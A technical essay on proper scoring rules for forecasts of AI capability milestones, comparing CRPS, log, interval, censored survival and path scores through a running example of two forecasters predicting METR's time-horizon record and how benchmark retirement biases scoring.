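Scoring a single range also gives every outcome inside it the same score. A would have scored 2.56 whether the outcome was 7, 16 or 38 hours. Bracher and colleagues therefore describe a weighted interval score, which combines the median with several ranges. For the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of forecasts from many research teams, they recommend using the median and 11 ranges. The same method could score the three percentiles that LEAP collects from each panelist, without fitting a curve through them.

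### Scoring the whole distribution

As the number of ranges grows, the weighted interval score approaches the CRPS. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, and an outcome z standard deviations from the mean, the CRPS is

σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ is the density of the standard normal. A has σ = 1 and z = −0.83, which gives 0.49. B has σ = 0.5 and z = 1.34, which gives 0.43. So B wins on this score as well, though by less.

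Almost all of A's CRPS penalty (0.48 of the 0.49) comes from thresholds above 9 hours, which A thought the record would probably pass. Almost all of B's comes from thresholds below 9 hours, which B thought the record would probably not pass. The 8-hour question revealed only B's mistake, and a 16-hour question would have revealed only A's.

The CRPS also equals the average distance from the outcome to a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. For A, this is 1.06 − 0.56, and for B it is 0.71 − 0.28. More is subtracted for A because its forecast is more uncertain, but not enough to make up for its draws being farther from 9 hours on average.

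A's log score is 1.26 and B's is 1.12, so B wins again with the lower score. In hours, A put a density of about 4.5% per hour on the outcome and B put about 5.2%.

A scorer also has to decide how to score outcomes outside the question's range. Suppose the question accepts densities only up to 32 hours. A leaves 16% for anything higher, and B leaves about 0.00003%. Metaculus scores such an outcome like a yes-or-no question, using only the total probability the forecaster left beyond the limit. If the record passed 32 hours, the log score would be 1.8 for A and 15 for B before any cap on extreme scores.

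This mixture of densities and a lump of probability still gives a proper score. For an outcome inside the range, the log score is the sum of two terms, minus the log of the probability that the outcome is in the range and minus the log of the density given that it is. If a scorer kept only the second term, forecasters could put nearly all of their probability outside the range without penalty. In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025) avoid this by treating everything outside the range as a single outcome and then applying the original score. They prove that forecasters get the best expected score by honestly reporting both the probability of the range and the density within it.

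Capping very bad scores is riskier. FluSight, the flu-forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, capped the penalty at 10. According to Bracher and colleagues, that made the score improper, because lowering a tiny probability to zero doesn't increase the penalty. Metaculus instead adds a small uniform density to every forecast before taking the logarithm, so the worst possible baseline score is −230 on a question about a quantity, compared with −897 on a yes-or-no question.

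### Hours or doublings

B's margin on the CRPS depends heavily on the unit. In hours, A's CRPS is 4.8 and B's is 2.1, a much wider gap than 0.49 to 0.43. A record of 10 hours would even have changed the winner:

| If the record had been 10 hours | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS in doublings | 0.41 | 0.56 | A |
| CRPS in hours | 4.2 | 3.0 | B |
| Log score, in doublings | 1.15 | 1.58 | A |
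| Log score, in hours | 3.08 | 3.51 | A |

Every row uses the same forecasts and outcome. A has the better CRPS once the record passes about 9.3 hours if size is scored in doublings, or about 10.9 hours if it is scored in hours.

Scoring forecasts in hours favors cautious forecasters because overestimates produce larger errors. If the record is 9 hours, a forecast one doubling too low is off by 4.5 hours, while a forecast one doubling too high is off by 9. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about epidemics. When a quantity grows exponentially, absolute errors penalize overestimating its growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. Taking logarithms before computing the CRPS turns it into a score for the growth rate. That seems the better choice for A and B, who disagree about how fast the record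 doubles.

The unit matters even more in an average over several years. If the record grows eightfold each year, an error of the same relative size counts eight times as much in hours as it did the year before, so the latest year would almost entirely decide the ranking. Bosse and colleagues compared seven models' forecasts of Covid cases and deaths in Europe on the original and logarithmic scales. Rankings on single targets mostly stayed the same, but average rankings changed considerably. The logarithmic scale penalized models more for missing the start of a wave and less for missing the turn after a peak. The combined forecast of all the teams ranked first on both scales.

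Scorers have to transform the forecast and the outcome before computing the score. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS afterward is improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues it favored overconfident models. Scorers also have to choose the scale before the outcome is known, because otherwise they could choose one that favors a particular forecast.

Benchmarks scored in percentages have a similar problem near the top. Suppose one forecaster predicts 95%, another predicts 99.5%, and the model scores 98%. The second forecaster is closer in percentage points, off by 1.5 against 3, but the first is closer in log-odds, off by 0.95 against 1.40. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, and the first forecaster expected 2.5 times as many failures as there were, while the second expected a quarter as many. Log-odds are more sensible if the remaining failures are the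 hard part, but a perfect score has infinite log-odds, so scores have to be capped just below 100%.

No scale makes every step equally hard. A scorer could use Fithian's fitted difficulty curve, but above 30 minutes it is nearly a straight line in log hours, so A and B's scores would hardly change.

With the log score, the choice of unit doesn't affect the comparison between A and B, as the last two rows of the table show. Both scores rise by 1.9 when the unit changes from doublings to hours, so the difference between them stays at 0.43. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proves that the difference is unchanged under any smooth one-to-one change of scale. The change multiplies both densities at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Du also gives an example in which the CRPS ranks one forecast of wind speed above another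 but, for some outcomes, reverses the ranking once both are converted into wind power.

### Which mistakes each score forgives

Both scores reward honesty on average, but they treat wrong forecasts differently. The table gives the expected score for reporting the right mean with various standard deviations when A's distribution is exactly right.

| Reported standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
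|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 (too narrow) | 0.61 | 2.23 |
| 2 (too wide) | 0.66 | 1.74 |

The CRPS penalizes a forecast that is too wide by a factor of two twice as much as one that is too narrow by the same factor. The log score penalizes the narrow one about 2.5 times as much as the wide one. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS penalizes the wide forecast more whatever the shape of the distribution. The log score penalizes the narrow forecast more for the normal and most of the other families they examined.

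The CRPS can penalize overconfidence very lightly. A forecaster who reports only the correct median, with no uncertainty, gets an expected score of 0.80, which is better than the 0.83 for a forecaster whose distribution is three times too wide. Under the log score, the median-only forecast would get an infinite penalty.

This also affects rankings in practice. In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub data, Buchweitz and colleagues found that the combined forecast came first on both scores, but the model that came sixth on the log score came second on the CRPS. Forecasters with wide distributions generally ranked at least as high on the log score as on the CRPS, and the reverse was true for those with narrow ones.

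A large error would hurt B's score more than A's, because B's distribution is half as wide. If the record had reached 24 hours, B would have had a CRPS of 1.80 and a log score of 8.9, compared with 0.37 and 1.1 for A. B would need about 22 years like the actual one to make up for one such year on the CRPS, and about 56 on the log score.

There are good arguments for both the log score and the weighted interval score. Bracher and colleagues illustrate the case for scoring by distance from the outcome with two forecasts of a count, such as hospital beds needed, that turns out to be 190. One forecast has a 95th percentile of 118 and the other 128. The log score ranks the first higher because its longer tail gives 190 slightly more probability. The weighted interval score ranks the second higher, and so would a hospital, because it would have prepared more beds using that forecast.

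Du objects that the CRPS can give forecasters credit for being near an outcome they ruled out. For example, a forecaster who expects either a stall or a breakthrough might put half of the probability on a record of exactly 4 hours and half on exactly 32. The CRPS is 0.75 whether the record turns out to be 4 hours, 32 hours or 9 hours, which the forecaster thought impossible. Du recommends always including the log score.

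For AI capabilities, Du's advice seems right when forecasters provide a full distribution. Bracher and colleagues themselves say that the log score may suit cases where a single badly wrong forecast has severe consequences, and a confident forecast of slow progress before a fast year is such a case. When forecasters give only a few percentiles, the quantile and interval scores are safer, because computing the log score would require fitting a curve, and the score would then depend on the curve's tails.

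### When the date arrives without a good answer

The size at 12 months does not show when the record reached it. A jump to 9 hours gives A and B the same scores whether it happens in the second month or the last week. A company that needed stronger security once the record reached 8 hours would have been exposed for ten months in the first case and a few days in the second. Asking for the size on additional dates recovers some of this information but requires more questions.

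A more awkward problem is that the benchmark may not last until the date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original time horizon took people 8 hours or less. In April, the subheading of Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI "might be obsolete soon". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update that month added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. A question written in January about one suite could therefore come due after METR had moved to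 another.

This affects A more than B, because A gave an even chance to a record above 16 hours, beyond the reliable range of METR's 228-task suite. The natural repair is to count everything over 16 hours as one outcome and stop adding up the CRPS there. (Quantile loss works with such a limit too.)

Adding the limit reverses the CRPS result. A's score falls from 0.49 to 0.38 while B's stays at 0.43, so A wins. The limit removes the part of A's penalty that came from spreading probability over 32 hours, 64 hours and beyond. Both versions of CRPS are proper, but they reward different kinds of accuracy, so the question should state the limit before anyone answers. B still wins on the log score, which is the same with or without the limit because the record of 9 hours is well below it.

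A change in method can also change the outcome. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR adopted that change halfway through the year, the 9-hour record would become at least 11.5 hours, and A would win on the CRPS by 0.32 to 0.75. Naming the version of the measure in the question prevents this, as long as someone still publishes that version on the forecast date.

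The record also moves in jumps, so a single release near the deadline can decide the result. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted METR's result for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, and one commenter expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year. By the end of the year, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its list at 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). No earlier model on the list had passed three hours, so that one addition raised the record by at least 0.7 doublings, about as much as B's median missed by.

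Suppose a 12-hour model had joined the list just before the end of A and B's year. A's CRPS would have been 0.30 and B's 0.81. If it had joined a week later, the scores would have been 0.49 and 0.43. A question about the average record over the last three months would be less sensitive to a one-week difference in release date. Forecasters can also widen their ranges to allow for a late release, which will improve their scores on average if such releases are as common as they think.

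## The case for forecasting the date at which a fixed size is reached

People who have to prepare for a capability usually want to know when it will arrive. Suppose the company that needs stronger security once the record reaches 8 hours takes six months to put it in place. A's median date for 8 hours is 8 months away and B's is 16. The company has to start within two months if it trusts A, but can wait ten if it trusts B. A forecast of the record's size at month 12 doesn't give the company the date it needs. Taggart and colleagues list many other fields where the timing of an event matters as well as whether it happens, including cancer survival, tsunami arrivals, loan defaults and warranty claims.

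A date question also lets its writer choose a threshold that the benchmark can measure. METR considers its 228-task suite reliable up to 16 hours, so "When will the record reach 8 hours?" has a trustworthy answer even if the record later goes far beyond 16. A question about how high the record will be on a given date would be hard to answer reliably with the same suite if the record were far beyond 16 hours by then.

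An AI milestone may take decades to arrive, but survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, can score a forecast of its date before then. Medical researchers can't wait for every patient in a study to die before they compare treatments, so they developed these methods to learn from the patients who are still alive.

### Survival, hazard and "never"

For a fixed threshold x, the survival function is the probability that the record has not reached x by date t:

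S(t) = P(T(x) > t) = 1 − G(x, t).

The survival function starts at 1 and never rises. For the 8-hour milestone, A's is 84% at 6 months and 16% at 12 months, while B's is still almost 100% at 6 months and 84% at 12 months.

The hazard is the rate at which the milestone arrives among the cases where it hasn't arrived yet. If f(t) is the forecast density of the date, then

h(t) = f(t)/S(t).

At 6 months, A's density is 0.16 per month and its survival probability is 0.84, so its hazard is about 19% a month. B's hazard is practically zero at 6 months and reaches 15% a month at month 16. People who update a forecast regularly already think in hazards, since they naturally ask each month how likely the milestone is now, given that it hasn't happened yet.

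Some milestones may never happen. The forecaster can allow for this by letting the survival function level off above zero, and the level at which it settles is the probability of "never". A and B each leave about 0.1% on it. (Getting people to state a sensible probability for "never" is a separate difficulty.)

Even a 0.1% probability of "never" gives A and B infinite mean dates. The ordinary CRPS of their date forecasts is also infinite, because the squared error stays around two millionths at every distant date and CRPS adds it up over all future dates. The median date is still finite as long as the probability of "never" is below 50%.

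### Scoring a milestone that is still pending

Let D be the date of scoring. If the milestone is pending at D, the outcome is right-censored: the scorer knows only that T is later than D. The censored log score handles the two cases separately:

milestone happened by D: −ln f(T)

milestone still pending at D: −ln S(D)

If the date is known, the forecaster gets the usual log score. Otherwise, the score is the log of the probability they gave to the milestone taking longer than D. Like the log score on a question with a limited range, this rule is proper because it treats everything after D as a single outcome.

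At month 6 the record has not reached 8 hours. A gave this outcome an 84% chance and scores 0.17, while B gave it almost 100% and scores about 0. B's lower score puts B ahead, which seems fair given the evidence so far.

The penalty for a pending milestone is the sum of the penalties on a series of monthly forecasts. A date forecast implies a probability, for each month, that the milestone will happen that month if it hasn't already. The probability of getting through several months without it is the product of the probabilities of getting through each one, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. A's penalty for a milestone still pending after 8 months is 0.69, which is made up of 0.17 for the first six months, 0.23 for the seventh and 0.29 for the eighth. Each month without the milestone settles a yes-or-no question, so a date forecast can start to be scored right away.

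The threshold-weighted CRPS does the same for scoring by distance. It adds up the squared errors on the forecast surface only as far as the scoring date:

∫₀ᴰ (G(x, t) − 1{T ≤ t})² dt

By date D, everyone knows whether the milestone had happened by each earlier date t. Each term is an ordinary Brier score on a settled question, so forecasters minimize the expected value of every term, and of the total, by reporting honestly. At month 6 the score is 0.01 months for A and almost zero for B. The part of the forecast after D doesn't affect the score, so "never" causes no trouble and a forecaster who looks only a few years ahead can still take part.

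These scores can separate forecasters even when most outcomes are pending. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that forecast when rivers near Sydney would first pass a flood level within the next seven days. In more than 81% of cases the river didn't reach even the minor flood level in that time. At that level, the better system had a mean threshold-weighted CRPS of 3.3 hours and the other had 3.7, a statistically significant difference. But this took 665 rounds of forecasts at eight places, and there are far fewer AI milestones to score.

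### Why scoring only the milestones that happened misleads

Waiting until some milestones have happened and scoring only the forecasts for those can favor the worse forecaster, as Taggart and colleagues' simulation of product failures shows. Hannah, whose beliefs are right, should beat Penny, who forecasts failures too early. After four months, 21% of the 10,000 products had failed. On those products alone, Penny's mean CRPS was 0.237 and Hannah's was 0.315, so Penny looked like the better forecaster.

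Most of the products that fail within four months fail sooner than anyone should have expected, and Penny expects every product to fail sooner. The scorer had excluded the products that were still working, which would have exposed her bias. With all 10,000 products included and the threshold-weighted CRPS taken at six months, Hannah scored 0.232 and Penny 0.275. The censored log score ranked them in the same order, with scores of 0.546 and 0.711.

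Forecasters who know that only early events will be scored have a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early event. Suppose a scorer will grade the 8-hour question only if the record reaches 8 hours within six months. A thinks this has a 16% chance, but A's best report gives it a 100% chance, because the forecast won't be scored otherwise. In that report, the probabilities A really gives to each of the six months are all scaled up by the same factor, so that they total 100%.

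Judging forecasters only by AI milestones that have already been reached favors those who expected everything soon, just as a list of market crashes favors people who always predict one. Judging them only by predictions whose dates passed without the milestone being reached favors those who expected everything late. A fair test needs every milestone for which the forecasters gave a date, including those still pending.

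Testing an AI system only on past questions that have resolved can also reveal the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare this to a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveler already knows the answer, it must be yes. One set of test questions, all resolved by January 2024, came from a pool that included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Such a question can resolve by 2024 only if the answer is yes.

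Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set revealed their answers in this way, as did at least 10% in another set. The affected share is small, but milestone questions with distant deadlines are especially prone to the problem. Their remedy is to use only questions for which the tester could by now have confirmed any possible answer. For date forecasts, that means picking the scoring date first, then including every question and scoring the unresolved ones as pending.

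### The date scores of A and B

The record reached 8 hours at about 11 months. The table shows the scores a scorer would have calculated at four dates. Lower scores are better.

| Date of scoring | Censored log score: A | Censored log score: B | Threshold-weighted CRPS: A | Threshold-weighted CRPS: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.17 | about 0 | 0.01 months | about 0 |
| 10 months | 1.29 | 0.04 | 1.0 months | about 0 |
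| 12 months | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.7 months | 0.7 months |
| 24 months | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.7 months | 3.3 months |

At month 24, A has the better CRPS on dates, about 1.7 months against B's 3.3, although B had the better CRPS on size at month 12. The record, the beliefs and the type of score are the same in both comparisons, but the CRPS on dates adds up errors over dates, while the CRPS on size adds them up over size thresholds.

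The result depends on when the scoring stops. At month 12, B is well ahead on dates too, because A expected 8 hours too early and has already taken nearly all of its penalty for that. B expected 8 hours too late and is penalized for it only in the months after the milestone, when B still gave a substantial chance that it hadn't happened. B's total penalty passes A's about 13.7 months after the start, so B wins if scoring stops at the end of the first year, and A wins if it stops at the end of the second.

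Taggart and colleagues found a similar reversal in their simulation. Omar knew more about each product than Muli but expected the last part of its life to be three times as long as it was. Omar beat Muli when they were scored at six months, 0.380 to 0.440, and Muli narrowly beat Omar at twelve months, 0.920 to 0.943. Both totals were correct, because the threshold-weighted CRPS averages over people who have to make a decision at some date up to D, and the more distant the dates it includes, the more Omar's overestimate hurts them. The scorer should therefore choose D to match the decisions that depend on the forecast, and announce it before anyone answers, since choosing it afterward would make it easy to pick the winner.

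The margin is also fragile. If the record had taken about five weeks longer to reach 8 hours, B would have tied with A at month 24.

The ranking by log score doesn't reverse. B leads at every scoring date, and once the milestone has happened the gap is 0.14, the same as for the size at month 12. The gaps match because a single number in this example, the rate of doubling, determines both the size at 12 months and the date at which the size reaches 8 hours. Converting one to the other only changes the scale, which doesn't affect differences in log score. If progress were less regular, so that a fast year could follow a slow one, the two gaps would generally differ. A therefore wins on dates only under a score that measures distance in months. That score seems right for a company whose losses grow with each month it is unprepared, but anyone who cares only about how much probability the forecasters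 gave to what happened should still prefer B.

### Medians, ranges and mean dates

Many people give a date forecast as a single year or a range. Under censoring, scorers can use the quantile loss for medians and other percentiles, and the interval score for ranges, if they first replace every date after D with D in both the forecast and the outcome. Taggart and colleagues prove that forecasters still do best by reporting their true percentiles, at least up to D, but the scores can't distinguish between dates after D.

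With scoring at month 24, A's median of 8 months was about 3.1 months too early and B's median of 16 months was about 4.9 months too late. With scoring at month 12, B's median is replaced with 12 months, which is only 0.9 months too late. Early scoring loses even more information about high percentiles. A's 90th percentile is 14 months and B's is 28, but at month 12 both are replaced with 12, so they get the same penalty. In the simulation, with scoring at six months, two of the forecasters had the same 90th percentile after this replacement in about 97% of cases. Their scores were too close to separate statistically with 10,000 products, and separating them took 500,000. A 90th percentile in the 2040s will get no useful score for many years.

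Range forecasts can still be improved by learning from past errors. Taggart and colleagues, for example, forecast when the wind in Botany Bay would first pass 15 knots. They used the errors in the raw forecasts for 2023 to produce ranges for 2024, which cut the mean interval score from 6.02 hours to 2.66. The wind passed the threshold on 73% of the days in 2023, which gave them many examples, and they warn that rarer events would require more data.

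Mean dates can't be scored this way. Suppose two forecasters agree on every date up to 2030, and each gives a 60% chance that the milestone will have happened by then. One puts the remaining 40% on 2031 and the other puts it on 2060. Their medians are identical, but their means differ by almost 12 years. Events up to 2030 can't distinguish the two forecasts, so no score calculated in 2030 can reward both forecasters for reporting their own mean. Taggart and colleagues prove this in general, including when both means fall before the scoring date. A survey that plans to score date forecasts early should therefore ask for the median, not an "expected date" that respondents might take to be a mean.

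### Survival scores that reward the wrong forecast

A scorer who picks a survival score from the medical literature could easily pick a bad one. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) introduced the survival-CRPS in *Countdown Regression* to train models that predict when patients will die. They wanted the sharper forecasts that the CRPS produces, because the log score penalizes confident errors so heavily that models trained on it tended to spread their probability too widely, especially when most patients were still alive. They described their score as proper.

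The survival-CRPS can reward a forecaster for misstating their beliefs. For a pending event, it equals the threshold-weighted CRPS, but for an event that has happened, it adds up the errors over all future dates, including those after D. Suppose the scorer uses it at month 6 on the 8-hour question. If the milestone has arrived by then, A is penalized for all the probability that A placed after month 6. If it hasn't, A isn't penalized for that probability. A can therefore avoid the penalty by claiming to be certain that the milestone will happen by month 6, and the claim carries no penalty if it proves false. In the simulation with scoring at two months, biased Penny beat Hannah on this score, 0.005 to 0.007.

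In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) found the flaw and tested several other popular scores. For each score, they compared the true distribution with a false one designed to exploit it.

| Score | True distribution | False distribution | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival-CRPS | 3.884 | 1.646 | lower |
| Time-dependent concordance | 0.541 | 0.749 | higher |
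| Brier score for censored data, at one date | 0.220 | 0.204 | lower |
| Integrated Brier score | 0.032 | 0.031 | lower |

Time-dependent concordance ranked the false distribution above the true one in every example, even though the false distribution's dates were far off, because it measures only whether a forecaster puts events in the right order. In one example, the censored log score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, was −11.0 for the false distribution and −1.4 for the true one. It also ranked the true distribution first in the other examples, and Rindt and colleagues prove that it is proper if censoring is independent of the event.

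The integrated Brier score is the one to watch for because nearly everyone in the field uses it, according to Kopper, Rügamer and colleagues in *On Training Survival Models with Scoring Rules* (2024). It uses weights that are meant to make up for lost cases. If a study loses half of its patients before month 10, it will record only half of the events at month 10, so each one counts double. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Rindt and colleagues say that the score is proper at any one date if the weights are exactly right and the loss of patients doesn't depend on their characteristics. Sonabend, Zobolas and colleagues say in *Examining properness in the external validation of survival models with squared and logarithmic losses* (2024) that they have proved it improper even when the loss of patients is independent of the events.

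Rindt and colleagues seem to be right about the ideal case, because if a study records an event half the time and counts it double, the event gets its full weight on average. In practice the weights have to be estimated, and both groups agree that this causes problems. The effect may be small, since Sonabend and colleagues found no major difference in their experiments between the usual score and a version they consider proper. A scorer of AI milestones can avoid the issue by scoring every question on one fixed date, which requires no weights.

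### When someone retires the benchmark

That plan works only if somebody is still measuring the capability on the scoring date. A forecasting site may annul a question, and the maintainers of a benchmark may stop running it. The outcome is then censored at a date that nobody chose in advance.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend the scores to this case. If the benchmark is retired before the milestone, the scorer treats the retirement date as D. If the milestone comes first, the scorer doesn't know when the benchmark would have been retired, so they average over the possible dates. For the CRPS, this weights errors at dates after the milestone by the chance that the benchmark would still have been running. If METR's suite had an even chance of surviving each further year, the penalty for B's late forecast would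 be 2.8 months instead of 3.3, and A's score would stay at about 1.7.

The censored log score needs no such adjustment because it uses only the date of the milestone or of the retirement. Nobody has to estimate how long benchmarks tend to last, which is an advantage for AI forecasts, where such an estimate would rest on very few cases. For the other scores, Jonkers and colleagues say the scorer must use the same estimate for every forecaster. In their simulations, scores of this kind always ranked the true distribution first. Some older scores that took the weights from the forecast ranked it last of five in one setting.

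All of this assumes that the benchmark's retirement carries no information about when the milestone would have come. That assumption often fails for AI benchmarks, because people drop them when models have nearly solved them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and many other benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding as clearly saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) makes the same point about HumanEval, a coding test on which the top systems have almost identical scores.

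Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, describe the medical version. Patients with advanced tumors relapse sooner and also drop out of studies sooner. If researchers don't know the tumor grade, they assume the patients who dropped out were like those who stayed, and so overestimate how long patients go without a relapse.

When maintainers retire benchmarks because they are nearly solved, scoring only the remaining ones favors forecasts that are too low, much as a study underestimates relapse if patients leave just before relapsing. Suppose that 100 benchmarks each have a milestone, and that models would reach 50 of them in December. In November the maintainers retire 30 of those 50 because the scores are so high. At the end of the year 70 benchmarks remain, and models have reached the milestone on 20. A forecaster who gave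 each milestone a 50% chance was right, but gets an average Brier score of 0.25, while one who said 29% gets 0.20 (lower is better). Scoring the retired benchmarks as pending in November doesn't help, because that shows only that models hadn't reached the milestones by then. If both forecasters expected no milestone before December, neither is penalized on those benchmarks, and 29% still scores best.

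The running example shows how much one benchmark retirement can matter. If METR had dropped its suite at month 10, the record would have been 7 hours, and the log scores would have been 1.29 for A and 0.04 for B. B would have looked far better, although the milestone was a month away. If retirements came at random, A would make up such losses on questions where the milestone arrived before the benchmark closed. When maintainers drop benchmarks because the milestone is close, A still takes the losses but rarely has the chance to make them up.

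The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended no longer relying on a benchmark of 500 real software problems that OpenAI had released in 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. It also found signs that models had seen the problems and answers in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". On a benchmark like this, a forecaster who expected a score of 95% soon may have been too optimistic, because models could hardly reach that score by solving the problems honestly, and retiring the benchmark would hide that error.

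No one can fix this from the scores alone because, as Jonkers and colleagues point out, the data don't show how far an unseen link between the retirement and the milestone has distorted the result. Lillelund and colleagues propose a Brier score that includes an assumed strength for the link. Across 12 datasets, it came 12% to 16% closer on average to the score they would have calculated with no outcomes missing. The scorer has to guess the strength, though the new score still beat the usual one when the guess was somewhat wrong. With a few dozen AI benchmarks, it would be hard to defend any particular guess.

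A better approach is to keep measuring. The question's writer can arrange in advance for somebody to run new models on the old version after its maintainers stop using it. Occasional runs are enough. Suppose that METR drops the suite at month 10 and someone later finds that the best model from month 12 passes 8 hours on it. The milestone must have come between those two dates. Avati and colleagues give the log score for this situation as minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the interval. A gave it 11.6% and B gave it 12.3%, so the scores are 2.16 and 2.10. B is still ahead, but by about the same small margin as if METR had never stopped.

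The same idea works for forecasts given as a date ladder. *Survival Models* (2024) describes Yanagisawa's version of the censored log score, for forecasts divided into periods. The score depends on the probability given to the period in which the milestone happened or, if it is still pending, on the probability left for later periods. In LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, the median expert's probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60% put 10% on the years between the 2027 and 2030 rungs, while Mayland's answers put 38% there. If LEAP rules that the milestone came in that period, the median expert will score 2.30 and Mayland 0.97. If it is still pending after the 2040 rung, they will score 0.92 and 1.61 respectively.

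## The case for scoring the whole path

A has the better CRPS on dates and B has the better CRPS on sizes, even though each has only one set of beliefs and the record took one path. The forecast surface shows how this can happen. Each point on it corresponds to the steady pace needed to reach a given size by a given date. For 8 hours at 12 months, that pace is 2 doublings a year, and the record grew at 2.17. Nearly all of A's error comes from points that needed a faster pace than the record's, and nearly all of B's from points that needed a slower one.

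B goes wrong at paces between 1 and 2.17 doublings a year, and A goes wrong in the equally wide band from 2.17 to 3.34. At a fixed date of 12 months, each band covers 1.17 doublings of size. At a fixed size of 8 hours, the slow band runs from month 11 to month 24, while the fast band runs only from month 7 to month 11. A score in months therefore spreads B's mistakes over a range more than three times as wide as A's, while a score in doublings spreads them over equal ranges.

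The size score uses only one date and the date score uses only one threshold, so both leave out most of what A and B predicted. One remedy is to score the whole predicted path.

### Averaging over the surface

The scorer chooses a list of thresholds xᵢ and a list of dates tⱼ, and treats each pair as a yes-or-no question. The grid score is

Σ wᵢⱼ (G(xᵢ, tⱼ) − oᵢⱼ)²,

where oᵢⱼ is 1 if the record had reached xᵢ by tⱼ and 0 if it had not, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. Like the threshold-weighted CRPS, it is proper because it is a sum of Brier scores, provided that no weight is negative and the scorer sets the weights before the outcome is known.

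On a fine, evenly weighted grid, summing each date's column first gives an average of size scores, and summing each threshold's row first gives an average of date scores. The total is the same either way, so switching between columns and rows can't change the winner, though choosing a different grid can. Suppose the record keeps its pace through the second year and passes 16 hours in month 17.

| Grid | A's average Brier score | B's average Brier score | Better |
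|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 and 16 hours, at 6, 12 and 24 months | 0.037 | 0.191 | A |
| Every size from 2 to 32 hours (in doublings), every date up to 12 months | 0.062 | 0.054 | B |
| Every size from 2 to 16 hours (in doublings), every date up to 24 months | 0.055 | 0.099 | A |

B wins on a grid with a short period and a wide range of sizes, because such a grid works much like a size score. A wins when the period is long and the range of sizes is narrow, because the grid then works much like a date score. The nine-cell grid also exaggerates A's lead. The record passed 4 hours two weeks before the 6-month mark and 8 hours a month before the 12-month mark, and B takes a penalty of 0.71 for each.

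Each cell corresponds to a decision about whether to prepare for that size by that date, so its weight should reflect how much depends on that decision. A company that cares only about 8 hours would put all the weight on that row. When forecasters serve many users, it seems best to publish the forecast and outcome for every cell and let each user choose the weights.

The average also depends on how many easy cells the grid includes. Adding thresholds up to 1,000 hours to the one-year grid would push both averages toward zero, because A and B both rightly ruled those sizes out. The ranking wouldn't change, but B's small lead would look like a tie.

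### Links between dates

A grid score can't test whether a forecaster understood how the record at one date relates to the record at another. Suppose two forecasters agree that the record is equally likely to be 4 or 8 hours at month 6, and equally likely to be 16 or 32 hours at month 12. The first thinks 4 hours will lead to 16 and 8 hours will lead to 32. The second thinks the month 6 record gives no information about the month 12 record. Their probabilities for every threshold match at both dates, so their grid scores are identical. But if the record is 8 hours at month 6, the first forecaster is certain it will be 32 hours at month 12, while the second still thinks 16 and 32 are equally likely.

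To test such links, the scorer has to score the path as a single object. The energy score does this by treating the sizes at several dates as the coordinates of a point:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

y is the actual path, X and X′ are two independent random paths from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. With only one date, the energy score is the CRPS. If a fast start does mean a fast finish, the first forecaster's energy score is 0.35 doublings and the second's is 0.43. Lower is better, so the score favors the forecaster who is right.

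The gap is small, however. A third forecaster who has the link right but expects every size to be one doubling too high gets an average score of 1.06. That error worsens the score almost ten times as much as missing the link. Real forecasts have errors of both kinds, so a scorer could need a great many paths to tell from the energy score who understood the links, and AI forecasting has few.

The energy score can also handle several milestone dates at once, such as when the record reaches 8 hours and when it reaches 16. Jonkers and colleagues extend it to pending milestones by treating any date after the scoring date as the scoring date, as the censored quantile loss does. They used the extended score to train a model that forecasts when intensive-care patients will meet each of two criteria for acute kidney injury, both of which the same patient can meet.

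In 2015 the weather researchers Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed the variogram score, which concentrates on the links. It compares the size of the change between each pair of dates with the change that the forecaster expected:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

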